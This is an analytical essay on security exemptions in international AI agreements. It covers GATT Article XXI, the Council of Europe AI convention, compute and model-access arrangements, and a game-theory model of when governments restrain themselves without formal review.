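# Whether norms and restraint can replace formal review of security exemptions in AI agreements

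## What security exemptions are and how AI agreements use them

A security exemption is a clause in an international agreement that frees a party from its duties under the agreement when its security is at stake. Trade lawyers call it a security exception. Such clauses have been common in trade treaties since 1947 and have begun to appear in AI agreements. In these agreements, governments may promise one another *compute*, the processing capacity (chiefly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run AI models. They may also promise the use of a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, or *pre-release access*, which is permission for a government body to test a model before its developer offers it to the public.

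Treaties include security exemptions because few governments would sign one that obliged them to keep supplying a country that had just become an enemy. But a government that merely regrets a commercial promise can also claim a security concern, and if nobody may check that claim, the promise was worth less than it seemed.

Governments and scholars disagree about how to restrain such conduct. Some rely on diplomatic custom and self-restraint, some want a tribunal with the power to rule, and others would leave the security claim unexamined but compensate whoever loses by it. No tribunal appears to have ruled on a security exemption in an AI agreement, so the long-run evidence comes mostly from trade and arms control.

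### Who decides, and who bears the loss

*Abuse* of an exemption means invoking it for a purpose other than security, such as commercial advantage or political pressure, or invoking it far beyond what the security concern requires. A government can therefore abuse an exemption without lying, for example by using a real worry about one shipment to stop all shipments.

An exemption is *self-judging* when the government that invokes it decides whether its conditions hold, and no outside body has the authority to rule otherwise. Under *formal review*, by contrast, a court, panel or arbitrator examines the government's use of the exemption and can find that the government invoked it wrongly. A committee that can only ask questions and express regret does not provide formal review, because the government's legal position stays the same.

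*Restraint* is a government's choice not to invoke an exemption when it could do so unchallenged. A *norm* is a shared expectation about proper conduct, backed by criticism, reputation or reciprocity rather than by a tribunal. A norm is one possible reason for restraint, but a government may also leave an exemption unused because it had no occasion to use it, because its own exporters would suffer, or because it had another legal pretext. Forty years without a government invoking a self-judging clause are therefore weaker evidence of a norm than they seem, unless there are cases where a government was tempted to invoke it and held back.

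Much of the argument about exemptions conflates two questions that an agreement can settle separately: who decides whether the exemption applies, and what follows for the injured party, meaning the party that was counting on performance and did not get it. Domestic law on the taking of land separates them. Judges in many countries give the authorities wide freedom to decide that the public needs a road across somebody's field, but the owner still gets paid. A treaty could likewise leave the security judgment wholly to the invoking government and require it to compensate the injured party. It could also give a tribunal full power over the security judgment and leave the injured party with nothing whenever the tribunal finds the invocation justified.

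*Rebalancing* fills a gap in the second of these designs by giving the injured party a right to withdraw benefits of equal value, without anyone having to find that the other side misused the exemption. Trade law has a similar, older mechanism in the *non-violation claim*, a complaint that a measure took away an expected benefit even if it broke no rule.

### The clause that most others copy

Most security exemptions are modeled on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that 23 governments signed in 1947 and that is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The article opens with the words "Nothing in this Agreement shall be construed", followed by three paragraphs of exceptions, so it applies to every duty in the treaty.

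Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold any information whose disclosure "it considers contrary to its essential security interests" (Jean Monnet Program, 2025). Paragraph (b) lets a government take any action that it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in three circumstances. The action must relate to fissionable materials, which are used in nuclear weapons and reactors, or to the arms trade, including trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment" (*The General Agreement On Tariffs And Trade*, Marxists Internet Archive), or it must be taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Paragraph (c) lets a government carry out its duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security, such as enforcing UN sanctions, even where the treaty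 would otherwise prevent it (*Article XXI*, Occidental College).

The main difficulty in interpreting the article is the phrase "it considers". The phrase plainly lets a government judge for itself whether an action is *necessary*, and it may also let the government judge what its *essential security interests* are. On the widest reading, it covers the list too, so a government also decides for itself whether there is an emergency in international relations, which leaves nothing for anyone else to review. The United States takes the widest reading. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* quotes the American submission in a WTO dispute over Russian restrictions on goods in transit, which called questions of national security political matters "not susceptible for review or capable of resolution by WTO dispute settlement".

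Davies and her co-authors argue in *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* that the text and context of the article do not support the American position. *The First Generation of National Security Exceptions*, a book chapter on GATT and its legacy, examines the article's wording, purpose and drafting history and concludes that the negotiators never meant the discretion to be unlimited. WTO panels have also declined to read the article as wholly self-judging. The dispute is about who may check the list, and hardly anyone proposes that a trade panel should decide how many soldiers or chips a government needs.

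The list fits AI awkwardly. A chip for training models is not fissionable material. Whether it supplies a military establishment "indirectly" depends on who rents it and for what, and a cloud customer's work is hard to see from outside. The remaining ground, an emergency in international relations, can cover a war or, if a government stretches it, a long technological rivalry. Shipping chips abroad is trade in goods, but renting out time on chips that stay in the supplier's own data centre is a service, and a different WTO agreement governs services. The practical difference is small, because the exemptions in the services agreement and in the agreement on intellectual property follow Article XXI closely. The Jean Monnet Program's teaching unit includes a question about why governments kept so close to the old wording nearly fifty years later.

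Paragraph (a), which gets less attention than it deserves, lets a government withhold its intelligence even where a tribunal has the power to review its use of the exemption. The tribunal then decides based on what both sides choose to show it.

Article XXI requires no notice to the injured party and no compensation, and it sets no time limit. Anything that party receives comes from other parts of the treaty or from its own bargaining power.

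### A promise of 10,000 chips

In a hypothetical agreement, government A promises government B the use of 10,000 AI chips for one year, and in return B lets A's cloud companies bid for its public contracts. After three months, A suspends B's access to 4,000 of the chips for the rest of the year, citing its own security.

B has lost 4,000 chips for nine months, which is 36,000 chip-months out of the 120,000 promised, or 30 per cent of the bargain. Suppose that such a chip rents for 2 dollars an hour (a round figure, chosen for the arithmetic) and that a month has 730 hours. The missing capacity is then worth

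36,000 × 730 × 2 dollars ≈ 52.6 million dollars.

A may have acted because its intelligence service learned that a laboratory in B is passing chip time to a hostile army. Or A's own developers may have run short of chips and lobbied to get these back. Or A may want B to drop a tariff unrelated to computing. A can send B the same two-line letter in each case. The case is less clear if A has a sound reason to worry about 400 chips in a single data centre but suspends 4,000 because that is simpler or because its industry wants them.

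**Under restraint alone**, B can ask for reasons, and A can decline to give them. B can protest, tell A's other customers what happened, turn to another supplier next year, or look for a security concern of its own. None of this restores the 36,000 chip-months. Restraint can protect B only before the letter goes out, if someone in A's government asks what the other partners will think and A cuts the number from 4,000 to 400, or to zero. How often that happens depends on how much A needs B's goodwill. A supplier with many rivals has more to lose than one of only two or three in the world.

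**Under formal review**, B files a complaint and a tribunal examines A's use of the exemption. The questions it may ask depend on the clause. Under wording like that of Article XXI, it could ask whether there was an emergency in international relations and whether suspending the chips has any plausible connection with it. A tribunal with a wider mandate could also ask why A suspended 4,000 chips and not 400. Only nine months of the agreement remain, so if the case takes longer, a ruling for B would come too late to restore any chips, unless the tribunal can order A to keep supplying them in the meantime. At the WTO, the losing government can prevent a panel's ruling from ever becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Trade lawyers call this an *appeal into the void*. If the tribunal finds for A because the hostile army was real, B bears the whole loss of 52.6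 million dollars for something that may not have been its fault.

**Under rebalancing**, B does not have to show that A lied. It withdraws access to public contracts worth 52.6 million dollars, and A keeps the chips without having to disclose its secrets. The dispute is then about the amount. If B can find replacement chips only at 3 dollars an hour, it will put its loss at 78.8 million dollars, and it may add the value of the research it could not do. An arbitrator can settle this without hearing any evidence about intelligence. But B needs to hold something that A would miss. If B had paid for the chips in cash, it could stop paying for the 4,000 it no longer receives, but that would only save it the price of those chips, and it would have nothing else in the agreement to withdraw.

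An agreement can also combine these designs. It might let B rebalance at once and send the security question to a tribunal afterwards, with a heavier penalty if A acted in bad faith.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

Real AI agreements look little like the bargain between A and B. The most developed one is a human-rights treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, that also produced the European Convention on Human Rights. One of its committees drafted the text between June 2022 and March 2024, according to the European Commission (2025). Its ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius that September. The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a Berlin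 think tank, points out in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) that the convention, unlike earlier soft-law instruments, legally binds the states that ratify it.

The parties undertake to keep the whole life cycle of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the convention to what their public authorities, and private firms acting for them, do with AI. Each party must also "address" the risks from other private firms' work with AI, but it can choose how.

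Article 3(2) of the Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) contains the security exemption. A party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to the protection of its national security interests, "with the understanding that" these activities are consistent with applicable international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions and processes.

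This exemption is in some ways broader than Article XXI of the GATT. The activity only has to be *related to* national security, whereas Article XXI requires the government to consider its action *necessary*. Unlike Article XXI, the exemption also has no list of circumstances and doesn't require the security interests to be *essential*.

In another way it is narrower, because it omits the words "it considers". Read literally, the exemption makes whether an activity relates to the protection of national security a question of fact, which a government can get wrong. The same convention does use those words in Article 16, which has each party weigh measures such as a ban on certain uses of AI where *it considers* those uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A lawyer arguing that Article 3(2) is not self-judging would start from this difference in wording.

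The meaning of the "understanding" is less clear. It may be a condition, in which case a party whose security service uses AI for unlawful surveillance loses the exemption, and the convention applies to that surveillance in full. Or it may record an assumption that the negotiators shared, in which case the exemption stands and the party has broken only whatever other law forbids the surveillance. The words "provided that" would have made it clearly a condition, but the negotiators chose softer wording.

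Even on the weaker reading, the understanding has some practical effect for most European governments. Members of the Council of Europe are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and a person whom a security service has wrongly watched can take a case to that convention's court in Strasbourg. The AI convention leaves existing human rights guarantees unchanged (Article 21), so the court can still address part of the problem under the older treaty. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have all signed the AI convention, but the Strasbourg court has no jurisdiction over them.

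Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the convention. Because this is an exclusion rather than an exemption, a government has nothing to invoke for defence activities. The provision also lacks the understanding about international law that applies to activities under the national security clause. The distinction between defence and national security will matter in practice, because the same AI system for sorting satellite images may serve both an intelligence agency and an air force, and a government that prefers to avoid the understanding has a reason to call its use defence.

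A third exemption, in Article 3(3), covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This excludes much of the work on unreleased frontier models from the convention without any reference to security.

If one party thinks another has stretched the national security clause, Article 29 says they must seek a settlement through "negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice". They can choose arbitration only if both agree, and the accused government has little reason to. The article also mentions the Conference of the Parties, the convention's standing assembly of representatives from the states and organisations that have ratified it. Under Article 23, the Conference can make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention and can help with the friendly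 settlement of disputes, but it has no power to find a breach. A single complaining party cannot be sure of getting a meeting, because the Secretary General convenes the Conference whenever necessary and has to do so only when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

The wording of Article 3(2) is not self-judging, so a government can be wrong about what relates to its national security. But no body under the convention can rule that it is wrong, which makes the exemption self-judging in effect.

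Article 26 of the convention obliges each party to set up or designate independent domestic bodies to oversee compliance, and Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. But both articles cover only duties that the convention imposes. If a party does not have to apply the convention to an activity, it does not have to report on that activity or open it to the oversight body, although it may choose to.

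Compensation has little place in a human-rights treaty. If country A suspends chip shipments to country B, B is harmed and can withdraw something from A in return. But when a party to the human-rights convention exempts its border surveillance system, the exemption harms the people at the border. Another government that responded by withdrawing human-rights protection from its own public would hurt only that public. The convention can therefore show how AI negotiators word an exemption and what forum they are willing to accept, but it provides no evidence for or against rebalancing.

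No one has tested the clause either, because the convention is not in force. It enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (Council of the EU, 2026) approved the conclusion of the treaty on 21 April 2026, and the EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). In late September, the EU was still the only signatory to have ratified, the Hungarian business daily Portfolio reported in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026; roughly, "Easy to sign, harder to keep"). No other ratification appears to have followed that autumn.

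The EU counts towards the five ratifications the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because it is not a member. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists none of the EU's 27 member states as separate signatories. The three will therefore probably have to come from outside the EU, and the candidates include Norway, Switzerland, Iceland and Moldova. Countries are still signing, including North Macedonia in May 2026 and Albania in June. If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, and the membership condition were met, the convention would take effect on 1 May.

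Critics of the convention fall into two groups with different concerns. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, the original edition of the GPPi report, objects to the coverage. He credits the convention with a flexible, technology-neutral foundation but expects its exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit its effectiveness. This is a forecast, since the treaty has yet to operate, but the text supports it because police, intelligence and military bodies account for a large share of the AI uses that most threaten individual rights. Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, is more inclined to explain the scope than to criticize it. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, she traces the treaty's handling of public authorities and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated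 it.

The other complaint is about commitment. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it is a treaty in form but has so far worked mostly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for having signed the first binding AI treaty and postpone the burden. He does not dismiss it as a sham. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

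Portfolio offers two reasons for the delay. The first is that parliaments and ministries are slow. The second is that entry into force would start the work of the Conference of the Parties, which could over time build common expectations about what the convention requires, when many governments treat AI as a matter of industrial policy and national security. If the second reason is right, it bears directly on the choice between norms and review. Some governments may be hesitating because the Conference might narrow their freedom, even though it can only interpret and recommend, not issue rulings.

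### Agreements about chips and models

The convention imposes duties towards people, but most agreements that distribute chips or access to models are memoranda, declarations or partnerships that create no legal duties. Several of these have no published text.

The Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum that the United States and the United Kingdom signed in September 2025, is a published example. It sets out how the two governments intend to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power, and makes its start depend on progress on a separate trade deal. In December 2025 the press reported that the United States had suspended work under the memorandum over complaints about British trade policy, which it could do without claiming a security concern.

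The Pax Silica declaration, which the US State Department launched with a group of partner countries in December 2025, works in a similar way. It sets out shared aims for the AI supply chain, from minerals through chips to data centres. Because it is a political statement, a signatory that later withholds chips from another does not violate a treaty.

Security exemptions in AI agreements with the Gulf states are hard to assess because the full terms are not always public. The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership in May 2025, together with plans for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, but did not publish the full terms with the announcement. The United States also has less need to negotiate a security exemption, because its export controls already do part of what one would do. Advanced American chips need an export licence to go to the Emirates,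 and the US Commerce Department can suspend or revoke that licence under American law.

In arrangements for testing models, one party is a company. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The government announced the memoranda but did not publish them. It described the cooperation as voluntary, which suggests that either side could end it, but the memoranda may contain confidentiality or security terms that the government did not announce.

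EuroHPC, the EU body that buys and runs shared supercomputers, including machines for AI, differs from all of these. Countries outside the Union can take part by joining EU funding programmes. Its rules are binding because they are based on EU law. Under the funding programme that pays for much of its computing, the EU may set conditions for organisations that are based in associated countries or controlled from outside the Union, but only if it has a duly justified security reason and the conditions serve to protect essential security interests. An organisation shut out by such a decision can ask the EU's courts to annul it. Judges tend to give the authorities wide discretion on security, but they can ask for the justification and strike the decision down if there is none. This is formal review of a security restriction on compute, but it exists inside a legal order that already had a court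 with compulsory jurisdiction, which A and B lack.

It is unclear whether a newer treaty, the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, contains a security exemption. Russia was one of the 29 original signatories in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and there are now 38, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). China keeps the official copy, and the date for entry into force is 26 November 2026. The organisation is meant to help countries exchange AI experience and technology. Клерк.ру's article mentions neither a security exemption nor a way of settling disputes, but it is a short news item, so the omission is not evidence that the agreement lacks them.

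| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Security exemption | Who decides | Remedy for the injured side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, once in force; only the EU has ratified | National security activities exempt; national defence out of scope | In effect, the party that relies on it | Negotiation; recommendations from the Conference of the Parties |
| EuroHPC access rules | Yes, as EU law | Conditions on some foreign-based or foreign-controlled bodies, for justified security reasons | EU authorities, subject to the EU courts | An excluded organisation can seek annulment |
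| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement (2026) | Yes, from its entry into force | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal (2025) | No | Not needed | Each government | Protest, or ending its own cooperation |
| Pax Silica declaration (2025) | No | Not needed | Each government | Protest, or ending its own cooperation |
| US–UAE AI partnership (2025) | Full terms not published with the announcement | Unknown; US export licensing does similar work | For licences, the US government | Unknown |
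| US memoranda on model testing (2024) | Described as voluntary; not published with the announcement | Unknown | Probably each side | Unknown |

The table lists an exemption as "not needed" where an agreement creates no legal duty, because an exemption excuses a party from a duty. A government that stops performing such an agreement has no legal reason to mention security. If A had promised the 10,000 chips in a memorandum of this kind, it could suspend 4,000 of them because of a hostile army, a shortage at home or a change of minister, and B would have no legal answer in any of these cases.

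The absence of a binding duty both helps and hurts the case for relying on norms. Governments have less reason to present a commercial motive as a security concern, so that form of abuse may become rarer. But a government that invokes an exemption, even a self-judging one, has to claim that its security requires suspending the duty. Other governments can compare that claim with what they know, and over the years they can spot a pattern of weak justifications. A non-binding arrangement produces no such record. Some of the most consequential restrictions may also fall outside intergovernmental agreements. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) recalls that Washington cut off all foreign countries from the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic for two weeks in June 2026. That restriction concerned access to a private company's products.

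## The case for relying on restraint

People who would let governments judge their own use of a security exemption can argue, without assuming that governments are honest, that reputation, criticism and the prospect of retaliation prevent most abuse, and that a tribunal would do more damage than the abuse it stopped. Successive American governments have opposed review of how governments use Article XXI, the GATT's security exception, and they trace their position to the negotiations that produced the article.

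### The debate of July 1947

In 1947, negotiators in Geneva were drafting a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO) alongside the GATT. The ITO was never created, but the security exemption in its draft charter became GATT Article XXI. On 24 July the Dutch delegate, A. B. Speekenbrink, said he had read the draft exemption many times and still could not find its meaning. IELP Blog's *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018) reproduces the verbatim record. He asked what an "emergency in international relations" was and what made a security interest "essential", and he feared "possibly a very big loophole in the whole Charter". Because the peace treaties were still unsigned, he said, he could call it essential to bring as much food as possible into his country, and could build up Dutch farming whatever the Charter required. He admitted that the example might be far-fetched.

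John Leddy answered for the United States, which had written the original draft. He said an exemption for any measure relating to a member's security interests would "permit anything under the sun", so the Americans had tried to limit it to interests that were really essential. They used "emergency" to mean a situation like their own before December 1941, when they were not yet at war but already kept imports and exports under rigid control. Leddy thought nobody could deny a member's right to determine its own security interests, but he called the clause "a question of a balance". It had to allow measures that governments needed purely for security without letting them use it for "measures which really have a commercial purpose".

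Speekenbrink replied that he could not improve the text. The chairman, Erik Colban, then defended it by predicting that, once the organisation was operating, its internal atmosphere would be "the only efficient guarantee" against the abuses that worried the Dutch delegate.

In 2018 the United States cited this remark in the WTO case about Russian transit restrictions, as evidence that the negotiators expected no formal review. Drawing on the American archives, Pinchis-Paulsen (2019) argues in *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security* that Colban was instead describing moral pressure that would support the organisation's disputes procedure, not replace it.

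The word "only" supports the American reading. But the draft Colban was defending did not yet include the words "which it considers". It also banned arbitrary discrimination and disguised trade restrictions, which a tribunal could have examined, so his remark is odd evidence of a plan to exclude review. He may simply have doubted that any wording would stop a determined government.

Later in the same meeting the delegates took up an American proposal to move the exemption into a new article covering the whole Charter. This version did let each member judge for itself what was necessary. Colban asked whether the delegates agreed that the exemption should allow no redress. Leddy disagreed. He said other members could not claim that a government acting under the exemption had violated the Charter, but a member hurt by the action should still be able to seek redress through the general complaints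 procedure. The Australian delegate welcomed the assurance and wanted it in the report, which Leddy resisted because a note on one article would raise doubts about the others. Pinchis-Paulsen finds nothing in Leddy's answer suggesting that the ITO could not decide whether the exemption applied.

The Americans also disagreed among themselves. One official, Neff, wanted the United States to have sole power to interpret the exemption. Another, Rubin, replied that the wording already left "a great deal of leeway for unilateral interpretation" without making the Charter illusory, provided that the government was really applying the exemption. A third, Evans of the State Department, expected that the ITO would have to find for the United States whenever the country had a genuine security problem. After the negotiations, the department prepared to tell Congress that a member that wanted to keep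 its evidence secret could establish its case "simply by testifying" that its measure was connected with one of the listed circumstances. In practice this is close to a self-judging clause, although the government would still have had to testify to somebody.

### The American reading of "which it considers"

The Office of the US Trade Representative set out the textual argument in the Russian case in its *Third-Party Oral Statement of the United States of America* (2018). The argument starts from the ordinary meaning of the words. To "consider" something necessary is to believe it necessary, and "it" refers to the member taking the action. On this reading, the test is what that member believes, and a panel cannot replace this belief with its own.

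They supported this by comparing Article XXI with other WTO provisions. Article XX of the GATT also allows "necessary" measures for aims such as protecting health, but it omits Article XXI's words "which it considers" and bans unjustifiable discrimination. The WTO's rules on non-violation claims apply where a party "considers and a panel or the Appellate Body determines" that the case qualifies. On this view, negotiators knew how to require a second opinion but did not require one in Article XXI, so a panel has done its job once it notes in its report that a member has invoked the exemption.

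The argument is weaker on the listed circumstances than on necessity, because a government can sincerely believe that an action is necessary and still be wrong that it took the action "in time of war". In March 2026, the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) proposed that each member determine for itself both whether its action was necessary and whether one of the circumstances was present. The proposal was for an authoritative interpretation, a binding reading that three-quarters of the members can adopt. The WTO's ministerial conference in Cameroon that month does not appear to have adopted it. In May the American ambassador, Barloon (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting*, expressed disappointment that members "could not deliver on key outcomes" at the conference. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* notes that most members share the panels' rejection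 of the American reading.

Other governments have shared Washington's view in the past. USTR's lawyers quoted Ghana, which in 1961 called each government the sole judge of its essential security interests, and the European Communities, which in 1982 said that their restrictions on Argentine trade required "neither notification, justification nor approval". Canada and Australia took a similar position that year. USTR added that some of these members had since reversed their position. All of them had been defending their own restrictions, so their statements are better evidence that this reading appeals to governments that need it than that it was a settled legal view.

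American policy has been steadier across changes of president. The Biden administration defended President Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs on the same ground, arguing in USTR's *Integrated Executive Summary of the United States of America* (2021) that WTO members "did not relinquish this inherent right" to protect their security. In January 2023 it told the WTO that adjudicating national security there had been a mistake, according to IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024). The two administrations may differ on the remedy for injured members. Biden's December 2024 proposal directed them to non-violation claims. Trump's March 2026 proposal does not mention these claims in its security section, and IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether that remedy is still available.

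### Why a judge might do harm

A government knows things about its enemies that it cannot show to a tribunal, and its own population suffers if the tribunal gets the answer wrong. In the hypothetical chip agreement, government A's suspension cost B about 52.6 million dollars. Suppose that, if the hostile army in the story is real, continued supply would do A 5 billion dollars of harm. If a tribunal weighs only these two possible errors, it should let the suspension stand whenever the chance that A is telling the truth exceeds

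52.6 / (52.6 + 5,000) ≈ 1 per cent.

A judge who cannot see the intelligence will rarely be 99 per cent sure that a government is lying. This is a good reason to let A stop the chips at once, but A may still owe B something. The argument also treats the 1 per cent chance that the government is telling the truth as fixed. Once governments know that a tribunal will accept any claim, some will make claims they would not otherwise have made, and the average claim will become less credible.

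Defenders of restraint also worry that reviewing security claims would weaken the tribunal. In its 2026 proposal, the United States calls litigation over essential security "futile", because no member would withdraw a measure it considers necessary for its security. If a great power ignores a security ruling, other governments learn that they can ignore rulings too, and they may do so in ordinary disputes over steel or beef. In October 2018 the United States warned that reviewing Article XXI would undermine the legitimacy of WTO dispute settlement and even "the viability of the WTO as a whole". The warning deserves to be taken seriously, although the United States was also the government most able to cause that damage.

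The remaining worry is that governments will not join an agreement, or will not stay in it, if they expect a tribunal to judge their security decisions. In *Saving the WTO from the national security exception* (2023), Maruyama and Wolff, two former general counsels of USTR, recall that sovereignty dominated the debate in Congress over joining the WTO. President Clinton had to accept a plan under which American judges would review WTO rulings against the United States, and the country could withdraw after three improper rulings. Maruyama and Wolff think the United States is unlikely to accept binding dispute settlement again unless other members agree that tribunals cannot review security decisions.

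The breakdown of the Appellate Body only partly supports this argument. The United States vetoed appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear appeals. But the main American complaints, as Maruyama and Wolff list them, concerned rulings on anti-dumping duties and on subsidies that pass through state-owned firms. Panels began to review security claims only in April 2019, which made an existing dispute harder to resolve.

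The need to attract signatories is also a reason both for and against formal review. A may refuse to promise chips if a tribunal can question its security decisions, but B may open fewer of its public contracts, or none, if A can leave whenever it likes. The 2026 proposal points out that many bilateral and regional trade agreements leave security judgments to governments, even between close allies. Allies may be able to accept such clauses safely because they have many other reasons to treat each other well.

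### How restraint could work without a judge

If no outside body can review an exemption, governments must have other reasons not to use it constantly. Alford considered those reasons in *The Self-Judging WTO Security Exception* (2011), after concluding from government practice that tribunals could not review Article XXI. In Opinio Juris' *The Self-Judging WTO Security Exception* (2012), he compared the article to a trump card that its holders seldom play. He argued that governments generally invoke it in good faith because they fear sanctions, accept the norm as legitimate, or see that restraint serves their own interest.

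Reciprocity is the simplest source of restraint. If one government stretches the clause to protect its chip industry, another can stretch it to protect its farms, so a major exporting country has reason to fear that such claims will spread. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, attributes seven decades of self-restraint to this concern, saying that governments did not want to upset the balance between their security and their promises to open trade. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) similarly holds that governments implicitly understood the exemption to be important but dangerous to the trading system.

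Reputation works through governments outside the dispute. A country deciding whether to build its hospitals' software on A's chips will look at how A treated B. If it expects the same treatment, it will buy elsewhere or demand a lower price, so abusing an exemption reduces A's income from future deals.

Criticism by peers is closer to what Colban had in mind. Pinchis-Paulsen draws on the trade-law historian Robert Hudec, who described how the ITO's planners relied on "techniques of the diplomat". Members would adjust the pressure on a government to the circumstances, so partial compliance did not count as failure. A tribunal has less room to do this because it must decide whether a government broke the rule. Diplomats can accept a smaller suspension or an earlier end date without asking anyone to admit fault.

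Restraint becomes a habit when officials stop weighing these costs each time. A ministry that has never cited Article XXI has no draft letter on file, and its lawyers will warn against sending the first one. *Security Exception in WTO Law* describes a "culture of restraint" in which governments refrained from invoking the exemption and from challenging measures others took for security. It advises members to settle such disputes by working together instead of forcing a panel to decide whether the clause is self-judging. But such a habit is hard to restore after a large country has broken it, because other countries reciprocate with claims of their own, and each new claim helps to excuse the next.

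Export controls, which governments use to keep sensitive goods from adversaries, may be an example of restraint despite strong commercial temptations. In *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*, Ikeda says many countries have run such controls without seriously abusing them for economic gain. He does not expect this restraint to last as national-security tariffs spread and the line between military and civilian technology fades, and he wants legal limits.

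Despite his conclusion about good faith, Alford warns that a self-judging exemption poses "grave risks" and, if abused, could undermine the whole WTO regime. He also lists other lawful ways for a government to serve its national interest, such as opting out of normal trade relations with a country or granting preferences to a chosen few. These options reduce the temptation to misuse Article XXI, which may partly explain why governments rarely invoked it until the late 2010s.

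### A repeated game

A simple game-theory model shows when these pressures should be strong enough. Suppose A and B renew their chip agreement every year, and A earns *c* each year that both honour it. In a year of abuse A earns more, *d*, because it keeps the chips and still receives B's side of the bargain. B notices the abuse with probability *q*. If it does, it retaliates permanently, and A earns only *p* a year from then on. A gives next year's earnings a weight of *δ*, between 0 and 1, earnings two years away *δ*², and so on.

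Lasting retaliation costs A the difference between *c* and *p* every year from next year onwards. Seen from today, that loss is worth

(*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) × (*c* − *p*) = *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*c* − *p*).

A suffers it only if B notices, so the expected loss is *q* times this amount. The gain from abuse is *d* − *c*. Restraint therefore pays when

*d* − *c* ≤ *q* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × (*c* − *p*).

If *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *p* = 1, A gains 2 by abusing the exemption once and loses 2 a year under retaliation. These numbers are illustrative. If B always notices the abuse, *δ*/(1 − *δ*) must be at least 1, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. If B notices a quarter of the time, *δ*/(1 − *δ*) must be at least 4, so *δ* must be at least 0.8.

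Now suppose that A is one of very few suppliers, so that B can do little to hurt it and *p* is 2.5. A then loses only 0.5 a year to retaliation, and the thresholds rise.

| Weight on next year that restraint requires | B always notices abuse | B notices a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation hurts A (*p* = 1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Retaliation barely hurts A (*p* = 2.5) | 0.8 | 0.94 |

The weight *δ* reflects both A's patience and the chance that the agreement will have lapsed by next year. If A values next year's earnings at 95 per cent of this year's but sees a one-in-five chance that the agreement will end anyway, its *δ* is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. That is high enough for restraint in only one of the four cases in the table, where B always notices and can hurt A.

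A larger temptation also raises the threshold. If a chip shortage pushes *d* from 5 to 9, *δ* must reach 0.75 instead of 0.5, even with *p* = 1 and abuse that B always notices. Restraint is therefore weaker during a shortage, when B may need the chips most.

### The conditions that restraint needs

The model implies that restraint depends on repeated dealings, visible abuse, an injured party able to retaliate, and agreement on what counts as abuse.

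Without repeated dealings, A has no future benefits from the agreement to lose. In the last year of a deal that nobody expects to be renewed, *δ* is zero, so any gain from abuse is worth taking. A minister who expects to lose the next election may reason similarly even if the agreement has ten years to run, since a successor will face the retaliation.

Visibility is harder to secure than it looks, because B has to detect why 4,000 chips have stopped working for it. B will certainly notice the loss, but A can keep its intelligence secret whether or not the hostile army exists. Other governments can raise *q* by asking A for its reasons in a committee, but not by much if A always answers that the evidence is classified.

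To retaliate effectively, B must hold something that A values, or have friends who do, and must be willing to keep withholding it even though this usually harms B too. If B relents after one year, with *c* = 3, *d* = 5 and *p* = 1, the most that A can lose is 2 × *δ*. This is always less than the 2 it gained, so A still gains from abuse however patient it is. Two years of retaliation would deter A if *δ* were at least about 0.62, but a small customer may not be able to hold out that long against one of the world's few chip suppliers.

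Disagreement about what counts as abuse does damage in a different way, because B may then punish honest conduct. Suppose that B mistakes honest conduct for abuse with probability *f* each year and retaliates just as permanently. Honesty no longer protects A fully, and the condition becomes

*d* − *c* ≤ (*q* − *f*) × *δ*/(1 − *δ* + *δf*) × (*c* − *p*).

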